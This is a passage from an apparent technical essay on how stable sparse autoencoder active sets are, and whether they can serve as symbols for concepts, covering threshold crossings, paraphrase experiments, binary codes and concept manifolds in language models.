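The obvious pair to check is the latents ranked *k* and *k* + 1. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, use the gap between these two scores as their measure of margin, without dividing by anything. The division can matter. If both rows have length 1 and the gap is 0.1, the distance is 0.07 when the rows are perpendicular and 0.22 when their cosine is 0.9. Two latents that respond to similar things rise and fall together, so they swap less easily than the gap suggests. For the same reason, the easiest swap may not involve ranks *k* and *k* + 1, and the margin of the set is the smallest distance over all pairs of selected and rejected latents. (A selected latent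 can also turn off without any swap, when its own score falls to zero.)

All these distances are worst cases, because they assume a move in the most damaging direction. A move in a random direction changes a score by roughly 1/√n of the maximum in *n* dimensions, or about 1/28 in 768 dimensions. A latent with a margin of 0.1 will usually stay active after a random disturbance of length 1, but a disturbance of length 0.1 in the most damaging direction will turn it off. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that small, deliberate changes to an input can alter the autoencoder's codes.

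### What a crossing does to the reconstruction

Under ReLU, only the active set changes abruptly when a latent crosses its threshold. The latent's strength shrinks to zero as its score approaches the threshold, so its contribution to the reconstruction has already vanished when it turns off.

Under JumpReLU, a latent that turns on goes straight from zero to its threshold, and the reconstruction jumps by θᵢdᵢ. The jump has length θᵢ if the decoder direction has length 1. The six-latent autoencoder reconstructs (0.51, 3.0, 0.1) as (0.51, 3.0, 0) and (0.49, 3.0, 0.1) as (0, 3.0, 0). The two activations are 0.02 apart, but their reconstructions are 0.51 apart.

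Under TopK, one latent's direction dⱼ replaces another's, dᵢ. Both latents have the same score *s* at the moment of the swap, so the reconstruction jumps by s(dⱼ − dᵢ) if *s* is positive. For example, with *k* = 2, the activation (2.0, 1.5, 1.4) has the active set {1, 2} and the reconstruction (2.0, 1.5, 0). Raising the last coordinate to 1.6 changes the active set to {1, 3} and the reconstruction to (2.0, 0, 1.6). The tie occurs at a score of 1.5, so the jump has length 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1. If *s* is zero or negative, ReLU sets both latents to zero and the swap has no effect. Huang and colleagues report that this is common when *k* is large.

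Of the three rules, ReLU disturbs the reconstruction least when a latent crosses its threshold, but its active sets are the least meaningful. A ReLU latent with a strength of 0.001 counts as a full member of the set, although removing it would make no practical difference. Under JumpReLU, every member contributes at least its threshold. Scores can still fall close to the threshold, though, so an input just above it may differ very little from one just below.

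### The odds that a set survives

Suppose the symbol for a concept is a set of 50 latents, and rewording a sentence turns each one off with probability 0.02, independently of the others. All 50 stay active with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If a match requires only 40 of the 50 to be active, it fails when at least 11 turn off, which happens about four times in a billion.

An exact pattern also requires every other latent to stay off. If the autoencoder has 16,384 latents and each inactive one turns on with probability 0.0001, they all stay off about 20% of the time. The exact pattern then survives only about 7% of the time.

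Real crossings are correlated, because latents with similar encoder rows respond to the same movement of the activation, and under TopK one latent entering the active set can push another out. At the opposite extreme from independence, suppose that all 50 latents drop out together in 2% of cases and otherwise all stay on. Then the full set and the rule that requires 40 latents both survive 98% of the time. Correlation therefore makes the strict definition fail less often than it would under independence, but raises the tolerant definition's failure rate from four in a billion to one in fifty. The binomial figures for tolerant matching, here and below, therefore understate how often it fails.

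### One missing entry in the table of animals

A single crossing can do more damage when someone derives the symbol from examples. In the table of four animals, the description of "bird" was {a, c}, the latents that robin and penguin share. Suppose *a* turns off for penguin.

| Input | a (bird) | b (flies) | c (animal) | d (swims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | on | on | on | off |
| Penguin | **off** | off | on | on |
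| Bat | off | on | on | off |
| Trout | off | off | on | on |

Robin and penguin now share only the latent *c*, so the description of "bird" shrinks to {c}, which covers all four animals. Penguin and trout now have identical active sets, so no rule that uses only the active set can tell them apart. Changing this one entry out of sixteen also reduces the number of formal concepts from seven to five.

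If we had fixed {a, c} as the symbol beforehand, it would now pick out only the robin. The fixed symbol has become too narrow and the recalculated one too broad, and both have an F1 score of 2/3 for "bird".

The problem grows with the number of examples. If a latent has a 2% chance of being inactive on each bird, independently of the others, it stays in the shared description of 100 birds with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and it almost never stays in the description of 1,000. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues had to relax the requirement to 70% of a letter's tokens. It is also why the strict version of formal concept analysis suits small, clean tables better than real activations.

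### When theory guarantees the same set

Sparse coding is an older technique that represents a signal as a combination of a few directions, called atoms, from a given list. The Lasso, a standard method for this, chooses the strength of each atom to minimise the reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 penalty. Statisticians have worked out when the Lasso finds the correct *support*, which is the set of atoms with non-zero strengths.

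Their guarantees typically assume that the signal really is a sum of a few atoms plus limited noise, that the method knows the atoms, and that the atoms are nearly perpendicular. They also need a *minimum-coefficient condition*, which says that every strength that is not zero must be well clear of it. A simple case shows how these assumptions fit together. Suppose an encoder measures the signal along each atom, all of length 1, and applies one threshold. There are *s* atoms present, with strengths between z_min and z_max, no two atoms have a cosine above μ in absolute value, and noise shifts any reading by at most ε. An atom that is present then reads at least z_min − μ(s − 1)z_max − ε, and an absent one reads at most μs·z_max + ε. A threshold can separate the two groups if

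z_min > μ(2s − 1)z_max + 2ε

With 50 atoms of equal strength and no noise, μ must be below 1/99, or about 0.010. Even random directions in 768 dimensions exceed this limit, since they typically have a cosine of about 0.036.

The support can still be correct when this condition fails, because the formula assumes that all the interference pushes in the same direction. If the contributions are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical error for atoms of strength 1 is about 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would then miss about one in 40 of the atoms present, close to the 2% assumed above. It would also wrongly turn on about one in 40 of the absent ones, or roughly 400 latents in an autoencoder with 16,384. Trained encoders often have fewer than 100 active latents in total, so they must do considerably better, but they do so through learned weights that these guarantees do not cover.

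The Lasso has its own version of a margin. An unused atom stays inactive as long as its correlation with the unexplained part of the signal is below λ, and the *encoder gap* measures how far below λ it is. The gap depends on *s*, the number of atoms exempt from this requirement. If 50 atoms are active and *s* is 60, up to ten borderline atoms may switch on or off, while the others must stay inactive. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), raising λ or *s* enlarges the gap. Raising *s* is the easier option, but it no longer guarantees a unique support, only a list of atoms that will stay inactive.

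*On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) contains a theorem under which the support stays fixed when the dictionary of atoms changes slightly, provided that every non-zero strength is some distance from zero and every unused atom is far from entering. These two conditions correspond to the two parts of an active set's margin, which involve the latents that could drop out and those that could come in. Because the theorem is about changes to the dictionary rather than the input, it bears more directly on differences between training runs, which a later section covers.

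Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove a more pessimistic result in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, that a learning algorithm cannot be both sparse and stable. Stable here means that changing one training example hardly affects the errors of the resulting model. The intuition is that a sparse method has to choose between two variables that look alike in the training data, and changing one example can reverse the choice.

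The theorem is about regression, where the rows of a matrix are training examples and the columns are variables. To apply it to a sparse code, we treat the activation as the target, the atoms as columns and the strengths as weights. Replacing a training example then means replacing one coordinate of the activation and the matching entry in every atom, which is different from moving the whole activation slightly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that active sets must be unstable under small movements of the activation. Xu and colleagues also prove that the Lasso's solution is the best one against worst-case disturbances of limited size to each column, so the Lasso is robust to those disturbances even though it is unstable when a training example is replaced.

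A trained encoder applies the same weights to every input rather than solving a new optimisation problem for each one. Under ReLU, moving the input by a distance *r* changes a latent's strength by at most r‖eᵢ‖, so the strengths are stable. The set of active latents can still change under an arbitrarily small movement, but only if the input is already close to a boundary. If the instability theorem applies to sparse autoencoders, it is more likely to apply to their training than to their encoding.

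The simplified encoder, which is linear and followed by ReLU, also cannot recover codes optimally, even when a method that searches for the best code could. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof of this by O'Neill and others. For search methods, they give the condition that the number of dimensions must exceed a constant times *K* log(*N*/*K*), where *K* of the *N* features are active. For 50 active features out of 16,384, that comes to about 290 before the constant, so 768 dimensions could be enough for a search.

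The main idea that carries over to a sparse autoencoder is the two-sided margin, which we can compute exactly for any input. We do not know whether activations are sparse sums. The decoder directions are estimates, and they are not close enough to perpendicular. The minimum-coefficient condition looks especially doubtful for language, because a text can be slightly sarcastic or vaguely about money, and nothing rules out features with strengths just above zero.

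### How much active sets change in practice

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) measured how ordinary changes to a prompt affect the active set. They used 27 existing ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders for eight language models, and 1,000 prompts such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They changed each prompt in six ways, leaving one phrase unchanged each time, and compared the active sets at the last token of that phrase.

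| Change to the prompt | Jaccard similarity | Original latents that turned off | Share of the new set that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence in front | 0.38 | 47% | 46% |
| Distracting task in front | 0.36 | 49% | 49% |
| Instruction such as "restate and answer" | 0.39 | 45% | 45% |
| Label such as "Prompt:" or other formatting | 0.38 | 48% | 50% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 19% | 20% |
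| Some words replaced | 0.78 | 13% | 13% |

Putting a label or similar formatting around a request turns off almost half of the latents active on an unchanged phrase. On average, adding a comma changes the active latents more than replacing Maya with Olivia, although only the new name changes what the sentence says. On this evidence, the full set of latents active at a token is a poor symbol for the phrase's meaning.

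The independent calculation shows what these rates would do to a symbol of 50 latents.

| Chance that each latent turns off | All 50 stay on | At least 40 stay on | At least 25 stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.36 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 13% | 0.0009 | 0.95 | almost 1 |
| 19% | 0.00003 | 0.65 | almost 1 |
| 47% | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00007 | 0.71 |

A rule that requires 40 latents to be active still works when words are replaced, fails a third of the time when punctuation is added, and is useless when a sentence is added in front. These figures apply to latents chosen at random from the active set. Latents selected for a concept might be more or less reliable.

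Most of this change is probably not accidental threshold crossing. Like the added adjectives, a new sentence in front should change the activation itself. When Mei and Ma prevented Pythia, a small language model, from attending to the inserted text, the typical change in the strengths of the most affected latents fell to 5–10% of its original size. They also selected latents whose values moved consistently in one direction under some versions of a change, and tested them on other versions. These latents moved in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents drawn at random from the same pool of large responses. Noise around a threshold would not be this consistent. The near-zero scores that Bolik and colleagues found for many lost latents do not show that these latents only just missed the threshold, since a score near zero can fall short by the threshold's full value.

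Paraphrases are a better test of whether a set follows meaning, because they change the wording but are supposed to keep the meaning. Huang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, mostly with 12,288 latents and *k* = 128, and compared texts with paraphrases that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. In their standard autoencoder, 69% of the latents active on a text were still active on its paraphrase. The gap they report between true and mismatched paraphrases implies that about 45% were also active on the paraphrase of a different text. The adjective experiment lacked a baseline of this kind, and here the baseline is high enough that many of the latents that stay active on a paraphrase would also stay active if the subject changed.

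A latent's margin above the cut-off predicts fairly well whether it is lost under paraphrase. Huang and colleagues sorted the latents by margin and divided them into eight equal groups. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the latents in the group closest to the cut-off, 45% in the fifth group and 0.6% in the farthest group. One latent ranked 128th for a sentence about the band BIGBANG, with a score 0.022 above the cut-off. It fell to 155th when the paraphrase replaced "transcends language" with a similar expression.

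These figures probably overstate the link. The groups contain almost exactly 128 latents for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include latents that TopK selected but ReLU then set to zero, and so were never active. Huang and colleagues also give the probability that a latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed. It is 0.73 at the layer they mainly studied and between 0.75 and 0.85 at six others, while the eight groups would imply about 0.90. The lower figures are safer to rely on. They show that latents with smaller margins are more likely to drop out, but a paraphrase also changes the values of some latents by a large amount.

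Rarely active latents were the least likely to stay active when a text was paraphrased. Latents active on 0.5% to 5% of activations stayed active in only 58% of cases, and in 47% in a larger set of texts kept for a final check. Latents active on at least half of all activations stayed active in 96% of cases. A symbol for "bird" has to depend on the rarer latents, because a latent active on half of all activations carries little information about birds. The autoencoder also had only 24 of the common latents, compared with about 2,600 of the rarer ones.

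To find out what causes the losses, Huang and colleagues varied the number of latents and *k* separately. The total number of latents hardly mattered. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced the survival rate of rare latents from 65% to 50%. The share of texts with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cut-off rose from 10% to 54%, although some of those gaps must lie between latents that ReLU would set to zero anyway. The harm from raising *k* conflicts with the absorption results in the last section, where a letter's latent was less likely to be missing when more latents were active, so there may be no value of *k* that solves both problems.

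One limitation of all these paraphrase results is that Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of a text's tokens before encoding them, although they had trained the autoencoders on single tokens. An average mixes many weak features, which could put more latents near the threshold than usual.

Numerical rounding should matter much less than wording. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding changes each coordinate by at most about 0.4%. For an activation of length 100 in 768 dimensions, the error has a length of at most 0.4. If its direction is random, it shifts the score of a latent with a unit-length row by about 0.01. Errors from earlier layers add to this. Rounding could still change the exact pattern of active latents, because some of the thousands of latents will be that close to their thresholds.

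### Remedies for brittle sets

Tolerant matching is the simplest remedy, and the survival rates in GPT-2 suggest it could work reasonably well for paraphrases. With 50 independent latents, a rule that requires 30 of them to match would accept a true paraphrase about 93% of the time and an unrelated text about 2% of the time. Correlation between latents would bring these rates closer together, and related texts are harder to tell apart than unrelated ones.

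The result still works as a symbol if there is a fixed prototype. Without one, identity is not transitive, because two sets can each share 40 of their 50 latents with a third set but only 30 with each other. Even with fixed prototypes, an input with 50 active latents can match two at once under the 40-latent rule if the prototypes share at least 30 latents, as robin and sparrow might well do. The rule still has a boundary, between 39 and 40 matching latents, but the set has to lose many latents to cross it instead of one.

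Huang and colleagues tried to widen the margins during training by penalizing small gaps at the cut-off. The penalty halved the share of texts with a gap below 0.01, from 54% to 27%, but it did not keep the right latents above the cut-off. The survival rate of rare latents fell from 58% to 43%. Reconstruction error also quadrupled, and the share of latents that were ever active fell from 97% to 73%.

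Their own method, pairwise rank stabilisation, acts on the order of the latents instead. During training, it compares a text with its paraphrase and adds a penalty when a latent active on the text does not score higher on the paraphrase than the latents just below the cut-off. On the final check, this raised the survival rate of rare latents from 47% to 56% with almost no effect on reconstruction. The rate rose by only 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell slightly in Gemma-2-9B.

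This remedy has an advantage over tolerant matching because the symbol remains a plain set of latents. But close to half of the rare latents still drop out. The sets also became more similar to those of unrelated texts. Overall retention rose from 69% to 76% for true paraphrases and from about 45% to 51% for mismatched ones, so the difference between them hardly grew. An autoencoder can become more stable by making all its active sets more alike, and this may explain most of the improvement.

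Statisticians use stability selection with the Lasso, repeating the fit on many random parts of the data and keeping only the variables that are selected most of the time. To apply this to active sets, one could encode 20 paraphrases of a sentence and keep the latents that are on for at least 16. If the paraphrases were independent, a latent that is on 95% of the time would pass this test in 99.7% of cases, and one that is on half the time would pass in 0.6%. The result is still a definite set, and probably a much better one than any single input provides.

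The averaged set is the symbol of a group of inputs that someone has judged to mean the same thing. That judgement comes from outside the autoencoder. The network processes one wording at a time, so it never has the averaged set available. The method also removes only unsystematic variation. If all the paraphrases begin with the same unrelated sentence, latents that respond to that sentence will pass the test, and latents that it turns off will fail.

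The last option is to keep the pre-activations, which show whether an inactive latent missed its threshold by 0.01 or by 2. No information is then lost when a latent crosses its threshold, but the result is hardly a symbol any more. The pre-activations are Ex + b, so if the encoder's rows span the whole space, one can calculate *x* from them exactly, and they are just a longer and less convenient form of the original activation.

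A compromise is to use the pre-activations only to mark each latent as on, off or too close to its threshold to decide. If ten latents are too close, the input is compatible with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, active sets, and a concept definitely applies only if it applies on all of them. This keeps the symbol discrete and shows which parts of it are uncertain, much as the encoder gap exempts borderline atoms. It would help with noise and rounding, but not much with an added sentence or a new label if those change the active set mainly by moving the activation well past the thresholds.

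## What activation strengths carry that the active set does not

The active set leaves out how strongly each latent is active, and these strengths can together hold a lot of information. If 32 of an autoencoder's 16,384 latents are active, the choice of which 32 can carry at most about 330 bits. Storing their strengths at 8 bits each, the precision Kola Ayonrinde and others used to compress such codes, takes another 256 bits. Discarding the strengths makes the active set a worse symbol for a concept only if those bits describe the concept, and there is some evidence that many of them don't describe anything a person would recognise.

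### Latents that make sense only when they are strong

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) point out that many latents are interpretable only at high strengths, and that tests of interpretability often focus on those strengths. For example, one latent in the small language model SmolLM2-135M seems to be active only inside documentation strings in Python code when its strength is in the top seven tenths of its range. In the bottom three tenths, it is also active in a wider range of texts that are not code. The active set does not distinguish a weak activation in one of those texts from a strong one in a documentation string.

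If weak activations have no clear meaning, they are a bigger problem for the active set than for the full code, which at least marks them as weak. A higher threshold would help with this, but Quirke and colleagues have a deeper worry that an autoencoder may use the exact strengths to store information that improves the reconstruction but fits no label. A higher threshold wouldn't prevent that, so they trained codes without strengths.

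### Training a code of zeros and ones

Their binary autoencoder adds one step after TopK:

z = Binarise(TopK(Ex + b))

Binarise replaces every positive value with 1 and everything else with 0. The reconstruction is then the sum of the active latents' decoder directions plus a constant, so the active set determines it completely.

In the earlier six-latent autoencoder example, the activations (2.0, 1.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 3.0, 0.1) both had the active set {1, 2}. With binary values, both would have the reconstruction (1, 1, 0). A binary autoencoder could tell them apart by using more latents, such as three with the direction (1, 0, 0) and thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A first coordinate of 2.0 would activate two of these and a first coordinate of 0.6 only one, so the reconstructed values would be 2 and 1. The number of active latents would then represent the strength, but this uses extra latents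 and extra places in the active set.

Gradient descent can't train such a code directly, because a step function is flat on both sides of its jump and so has zero gradient there. Quirke and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the real step but the gradient as if the step were a smooth S-shaped curve.

Most of the results concern skip-transcoders rather than autoencoders. A transcoder has the same kind of sparse layer, but it predicts a feedforward block's output from its input. A skip-transcoder adds a linear path from input to output that bypasses the sparse layer. This makes the test easier for binary codes, because the linear path can carry graded information.

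In SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, replacing a model component's output with that of a binary sparse coder raised next-token prediction loss more than replacing it with that of a continuous one. The binary coders also explained less of the variation in the activations. Both kinds were usually trained on 10 billion tokens, and the runs for the smaller model used three random seeds and several values of *k*.

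### Why the interpretability result depends on the weighting

To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues took 100 latents from each of four layers. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1, a language model, 40 activating texts. Llama wrote a description of the latent and then used it to classify 50 new activating texts and 50 random non-activating ones. In one version it judged whole texts (detection), and in the other a highlighted token (fuzzing).

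For SmolLM2-135M, the binary latents matched or beat the continuous ones on fuzzing score at every layer and every *k*. When scores were weighted by how often each latent was active, the binary latents often did worse, because a few of them were active extremely often. At layer 9, the most frequent binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent was active on more than 10%. One such binary latent was active in texts about diet plans, a cyclone and the visitor centre of the United States Capitol, with no visible pattern.

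An invented example shows how one frequently active latent can reverse a comparison between two codes. Suppose a continuous code has 100 latents, each active on 0.1% of tokens and each with a score of 0.8. A binary code has 99 latents with the same frequency and a score of 0.9, plus one that is active on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.80 for the continuous code and 0.90 for the binary one. Weighting by frequency leaves the continuous code at 0.80 but lowers the binary code to 0.57. The binary code's average falls because a latent picked from those active on a random token will probably be the uninterpretable one, even though a latent picked from the full list will probably be clearer than one from the continuous code.

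The second situation is the relevant one for active sets, because an active set lists the latents active on an input. An uninterpretable latent active on half of all tokens belongs to half of all active sets.

Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information previously held in weak activations moved into these frequent latents. They take this as support for their suspicion, which they say they cannot prove, that no decomposition can remove polysemanticity entirely. Their own results for the larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, are more favourable to binary codes. The binary latents scored higher on fuzzing, both unweighted (0.88 against 0.78) and weighted (0.80 against 0.66). The weighted detection scores were closer, at 0.70 and 0.67. This was a single training run, so it remains unclear whether the problem persists in larger models.

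Another way of training binary codes also seems to avoid the problem. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) set a latent to 1 whenever its score is at least zero. They don't limit how many latents can be active, but penalise each one by −*x* log₂ *x*, where *x* is the share of a training batch on which it is active. The penalty is 0.5 for a latent that is active half the time and about 0.07 for one that is active 1% of the time. A further penalty discourages latents from varying together. Cho and colleagues report that no latents were active too often to interpret and that their method found more interpretable latents than the methods they compared it with. They used their own scoring procedure, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Quirke and colleagues. Still, the frequent latents may be partly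 a product of the training objective rather than an unavoidable effect of removing strengths.

Rounding to 0 or 1 loses information, so even Cho and colleagues offer a "more-bit" version in which several binary latents together encode one real number, something like an activation strength.

Frequent latents are hard to interpret in ordinary codes too. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a model of protein structure, almost no latent in the high-frequency band was clearly interpretable. But Sun and colleagues found that some frequent latents track position or part of speech, and a description written from a few dozen examples could easily miss a role like that.

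High scores also call for some caution. One binary latent for words about searching had perfect scores on both tests but was inactive on some occurrences of "search". The tests did not detect this because their negative examples were random texts, which rarely mention searching.

### Probing with a few latents

Quirke and colleagues also used a sparse probing test, which trains a classifier to detect a concept from a small number of latents. They ran it before and after fine-tuning the sparse coders to preserve the model's predictions. These are the scores for SmolLM2-135M:

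| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The paper's text appears to contradict these figures. It describes the binary versions as worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. In the table, they are better at three of the four layers and worse at layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning. Averaged over the layers, they lead by 69.0 to 67.3 before fine-tuning and 69.5 to 67.6 after. Either this description or the table must contain a mistake.

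If the table is right, a few on-off latents can indicate whether a concept is present at least as well as a few graded ones, except perhaps in the earliest layer. Quirke and colleagues still advise against binary codes for most purposes, because of the frequent latents and the higher prediction loss.

### Binarising a code after training

Training a binary autoencoder adapts its latents to the absence of strengths, as in the example with three thresholds for one coordinate. An ordinary autoencoder is trained with a decoder that receives the strengths, so recording only which latents are active discards information that the decoder uses. Quirke and colleagues therefore show what a code without strengths looks like, but not what is lost when an ordinary autoencoder's code is reduced to its active set.

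*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that binary codes remove one channel of information and also change the trade-off between a code's size and its accuracy. It therefore recommends separately measuring reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to tell meanings apart, and the effect on the model's predictions.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, classified texts using binarised codes from existing JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, with about 100 active latents per token. For each text, they summed each latent's activation strengths over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the result. The tasks were detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), harmful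 prompts and toxic texts in several languages.

Summing each latent's strengths across tokens and applying a cut-off does not give exactly the active set, because strengths help decide which latents pass. A latent with a strength of 0.4 on each of two tokens has a total of 0.8 and counts as off, but on three tokens its total is 1.2 and it counts as on. The union of the tokens' active sets would include it in both cases.

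In the multilingual toxicity test, classifiers trained on binarised codes had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a classifier trained on the model's own activations. Part of this advantage may arise because the binarised codes combined information from every token, while the other classifier used only the last token's activation. Comparing the sparse codes with each other is more informative. Using all the latents with binary values worked about as well as using the strengths of the 20 or 50 strongest latents per token, but performance could get worse when Gallifant and colleagues binarised those smaller selections.

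A plausible explanation is that thousands of on-off values are redundant enough to make up for the missing strengths. A symbol for one concept usually consists of only a few latents, so it would have less redundancy. The tasks are also yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is toxic, which are easier to answer without activation strengths than questions of degree.

### How latents can tile a curve

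Some concepts have an internal order that on-off values capture only roughly. The days of the week form a cycle, and Joshua Engels and others found in 2024 that language models represent them on a circle. Years, temperatures, ages and colours vary continuously or nearly so. Researchers call the curve or surface such a concept occupies in activation space a manifold.

Suppose the days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, starting with Monday at 15 degrees, and four ReLU latents point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each latent's activation strength is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the day's, or zero if the cosine is negative.

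| Day | Angle | Active set | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 15° | {1, 2} | 0.97, 0.26 |
| Tuesday | 66° | {1, 2} | 0.40, 0.92 |
| Wednesday | 118° | {2, 3} | 0.88, 0.47 |
| Thursday | 169° | {2, 3} | 0.19, 0.98 |
| Friday | 221° | {3, 4} | 0.76, 0.65 |
| Saturday | 272° | {1, 4} | 0.04, 1.00 |
| Sunday | 324° | {1, 4} | 0.80, 0.59 |

The active set shows only which quarter of the circle a point is in, so it cannot distinguish Monday from Tuesday. The strengths give the exact angle and could place a point between two days. Latents *tile* a curve when they divide it up in this way, each covering its own stretch and overlapping with its neighbours. Neuroscientists have long described groups of neurons this way, including the place cells in the hippocampus, which are active when an animal is in a particular location.

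With enough latents, the active set could replace the strengths to any desired precision. The flat boundary of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent cuts a circle in at most two places, so *n* latents can divide it into at most 2*n* arcs with different active sets. Seven latents would be more than enough to separate the days. Separating all 168 hours of the week would take at least 84 latents, although the strengths of the original four would be enough if they contained no error.

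### What trained autoencoders do with curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold.

In *capture*, a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold, and only their strengths change along it. If strengths could be negative, the group would need no more latents than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions, such as two for a circle. In practice strengths are non-negative, so a circle around the origin needs at least three latents, because two can reach only the wedge between their directions. In *shattering*, different latents cover different stretches of the manifold and hardly overlap. *Dilution* is in between, with many overlapping latents on each stretch and no small group that accounts for the whole manifold.

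Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised encoder will capture the manifold under three fairly strict conditions: *k* decoder directions span exactly the right space, no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more in absolute value, and the reconstruction error is low. For a circle, where *k* = 2, the cosine limit is 1/3. The proof assumes that the encoder searches for the best latents one at a time, which a trained encoder does not do.

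They then tested trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data. They defined 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and line segments, and placed each in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They formed each activation by adding points from four of the shapes. The autoencoders had 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time. For each shape, they picked a few latents and measured how much of the shape's contribution those latents could reconstruct.

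The score was highest with about four active latents and fell on either side. With fewer, the autoencoder split the shapes among shared latents, and with more, it spread each shape over redundant ones. A peak at about four is a little strange, since most of the shapes need two to four latents each, and capturing four shapes at once should take roughly 8 to 16 latents.

To test a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on templates such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", with the number varied. The activations formed smooth lines, circles and other shapes. Moving an activation along one of these shapes gradually changed the model's output. For example, its descriptions of the temperature shifted from cold to hot. They then trained five types of autoencoder and repeated the test with small groups of latents. Reconstruction kept improving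 as they added latents, well beyond the number needed for capture, which they interpret as dilution.

Most of the autoencoders had some latents for a year's decade and others for its last digit. Together, a latent for the 1980s and one for years ending in 7 would identify 1987, much as a symbol should. But the latents' strengths rise and fall smoothly across years and overlap with those of their neighbours, so the latents for 6 and 8 may also be active. The active set then narrows the year only to a few adjacent ones, and finding the exact year requires comparing strengths.

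For the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues coloured each point by its strongest latent and found regions that matched individual days. The colouring depends on knowing which latent is strongest, and the active set omits this information, even though the result looks like a set of discrete symbols.

### The latents for one day and the latents for all days

A concept like "day of the week" involves two sets of latents. The first contains the latents active on a single input, such as a sentence about Tuesday. The second contains all the latents that help represent the concept across inputs. In the example with four latents, the second set is {1, 2, 3, 4}, but at most two of them are active on any one input.

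The relationship between the two sets depends on how the autoencoder represents the manifold. Under capture, they are the same, so the active set can stand for "day of the week" but not for any particular day. Under shattering, the active set can stand for Tuesday, but different days may have no latents in common. No input would then activate every latent in the group, so a conjunction of them would be empty. In formal concept analysis, the set of latents shared by all seven days would be empty, and every input would satisfy it. A rule for "day of the week" would have to require at least one latent in the group to be active, which is a tolerant match with the lowest possible threshold.

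Under dilution, neither definition fully works, because several latents are active for each day and many of them are also active for neighbouring days. An active set can then identify a concept between the general one and the specific one, such as "early in the week".

Bhalla and colleagues used only on-off values to find the whole group without labels. They fitted an Ising model, which gives each latent a tendency to be active and each pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Capture produces mostly positive couplings within a group, shattering produces mostly negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. A latent that is active almost everywhere has weak couplings, so it does not cause unrelated latents to be grouped together.

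These couplings clearly separated three groups of three latents each, for colours, days and temperatures. So did a simpler measure of how often latents are active together, but neither the similarity of decoder directions nor the correlation between strengths did. The test used only nine latents, but it suggests that the on-off pattern is better than the strengths for identifying *which* latents belong to a concept, though worse for finding a position within it. A search across a whole autoencoder also found a group that nobody had labelled, for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call the method a workaround, because latents with mixed roles blur the groups.

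### Latents that occur together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents in a similar way in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same token and measured the overlap between their sets of tokens by Jaccard similarity. They then removed the weaker links until the remaining clusters were small enough to study. For GPT-2, they usually counted a latent as active only above a strength of 1.5, which removed some of the weak activations before counting.

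One cluster in GPT-2 has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that, on its own, seems to be another latent for Tuesday. When combined with a day's latent, the eighth marks the absence of a space before the word. The token for "Friday" with a space activates only the Friday latent, while the token without a space also activates the eighth. The active set captures this distinction, but inspecting the eighth latent alone would not have revealed it.

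The strengths in this cluster add less essential information. The Friday latent is stronger on "Friday" than on the abbreviation "Fri", which Clarke and colleagues suggest may reflect certainty about the day. Each day's latent is active only on its own day, so {Monday} overlaps with {Tuesday} no more than with {Thursday}, and the strengths don't show which days are neighbours either. Clarke and colleagues attribute the cyclic order of the days to the latents' directions.

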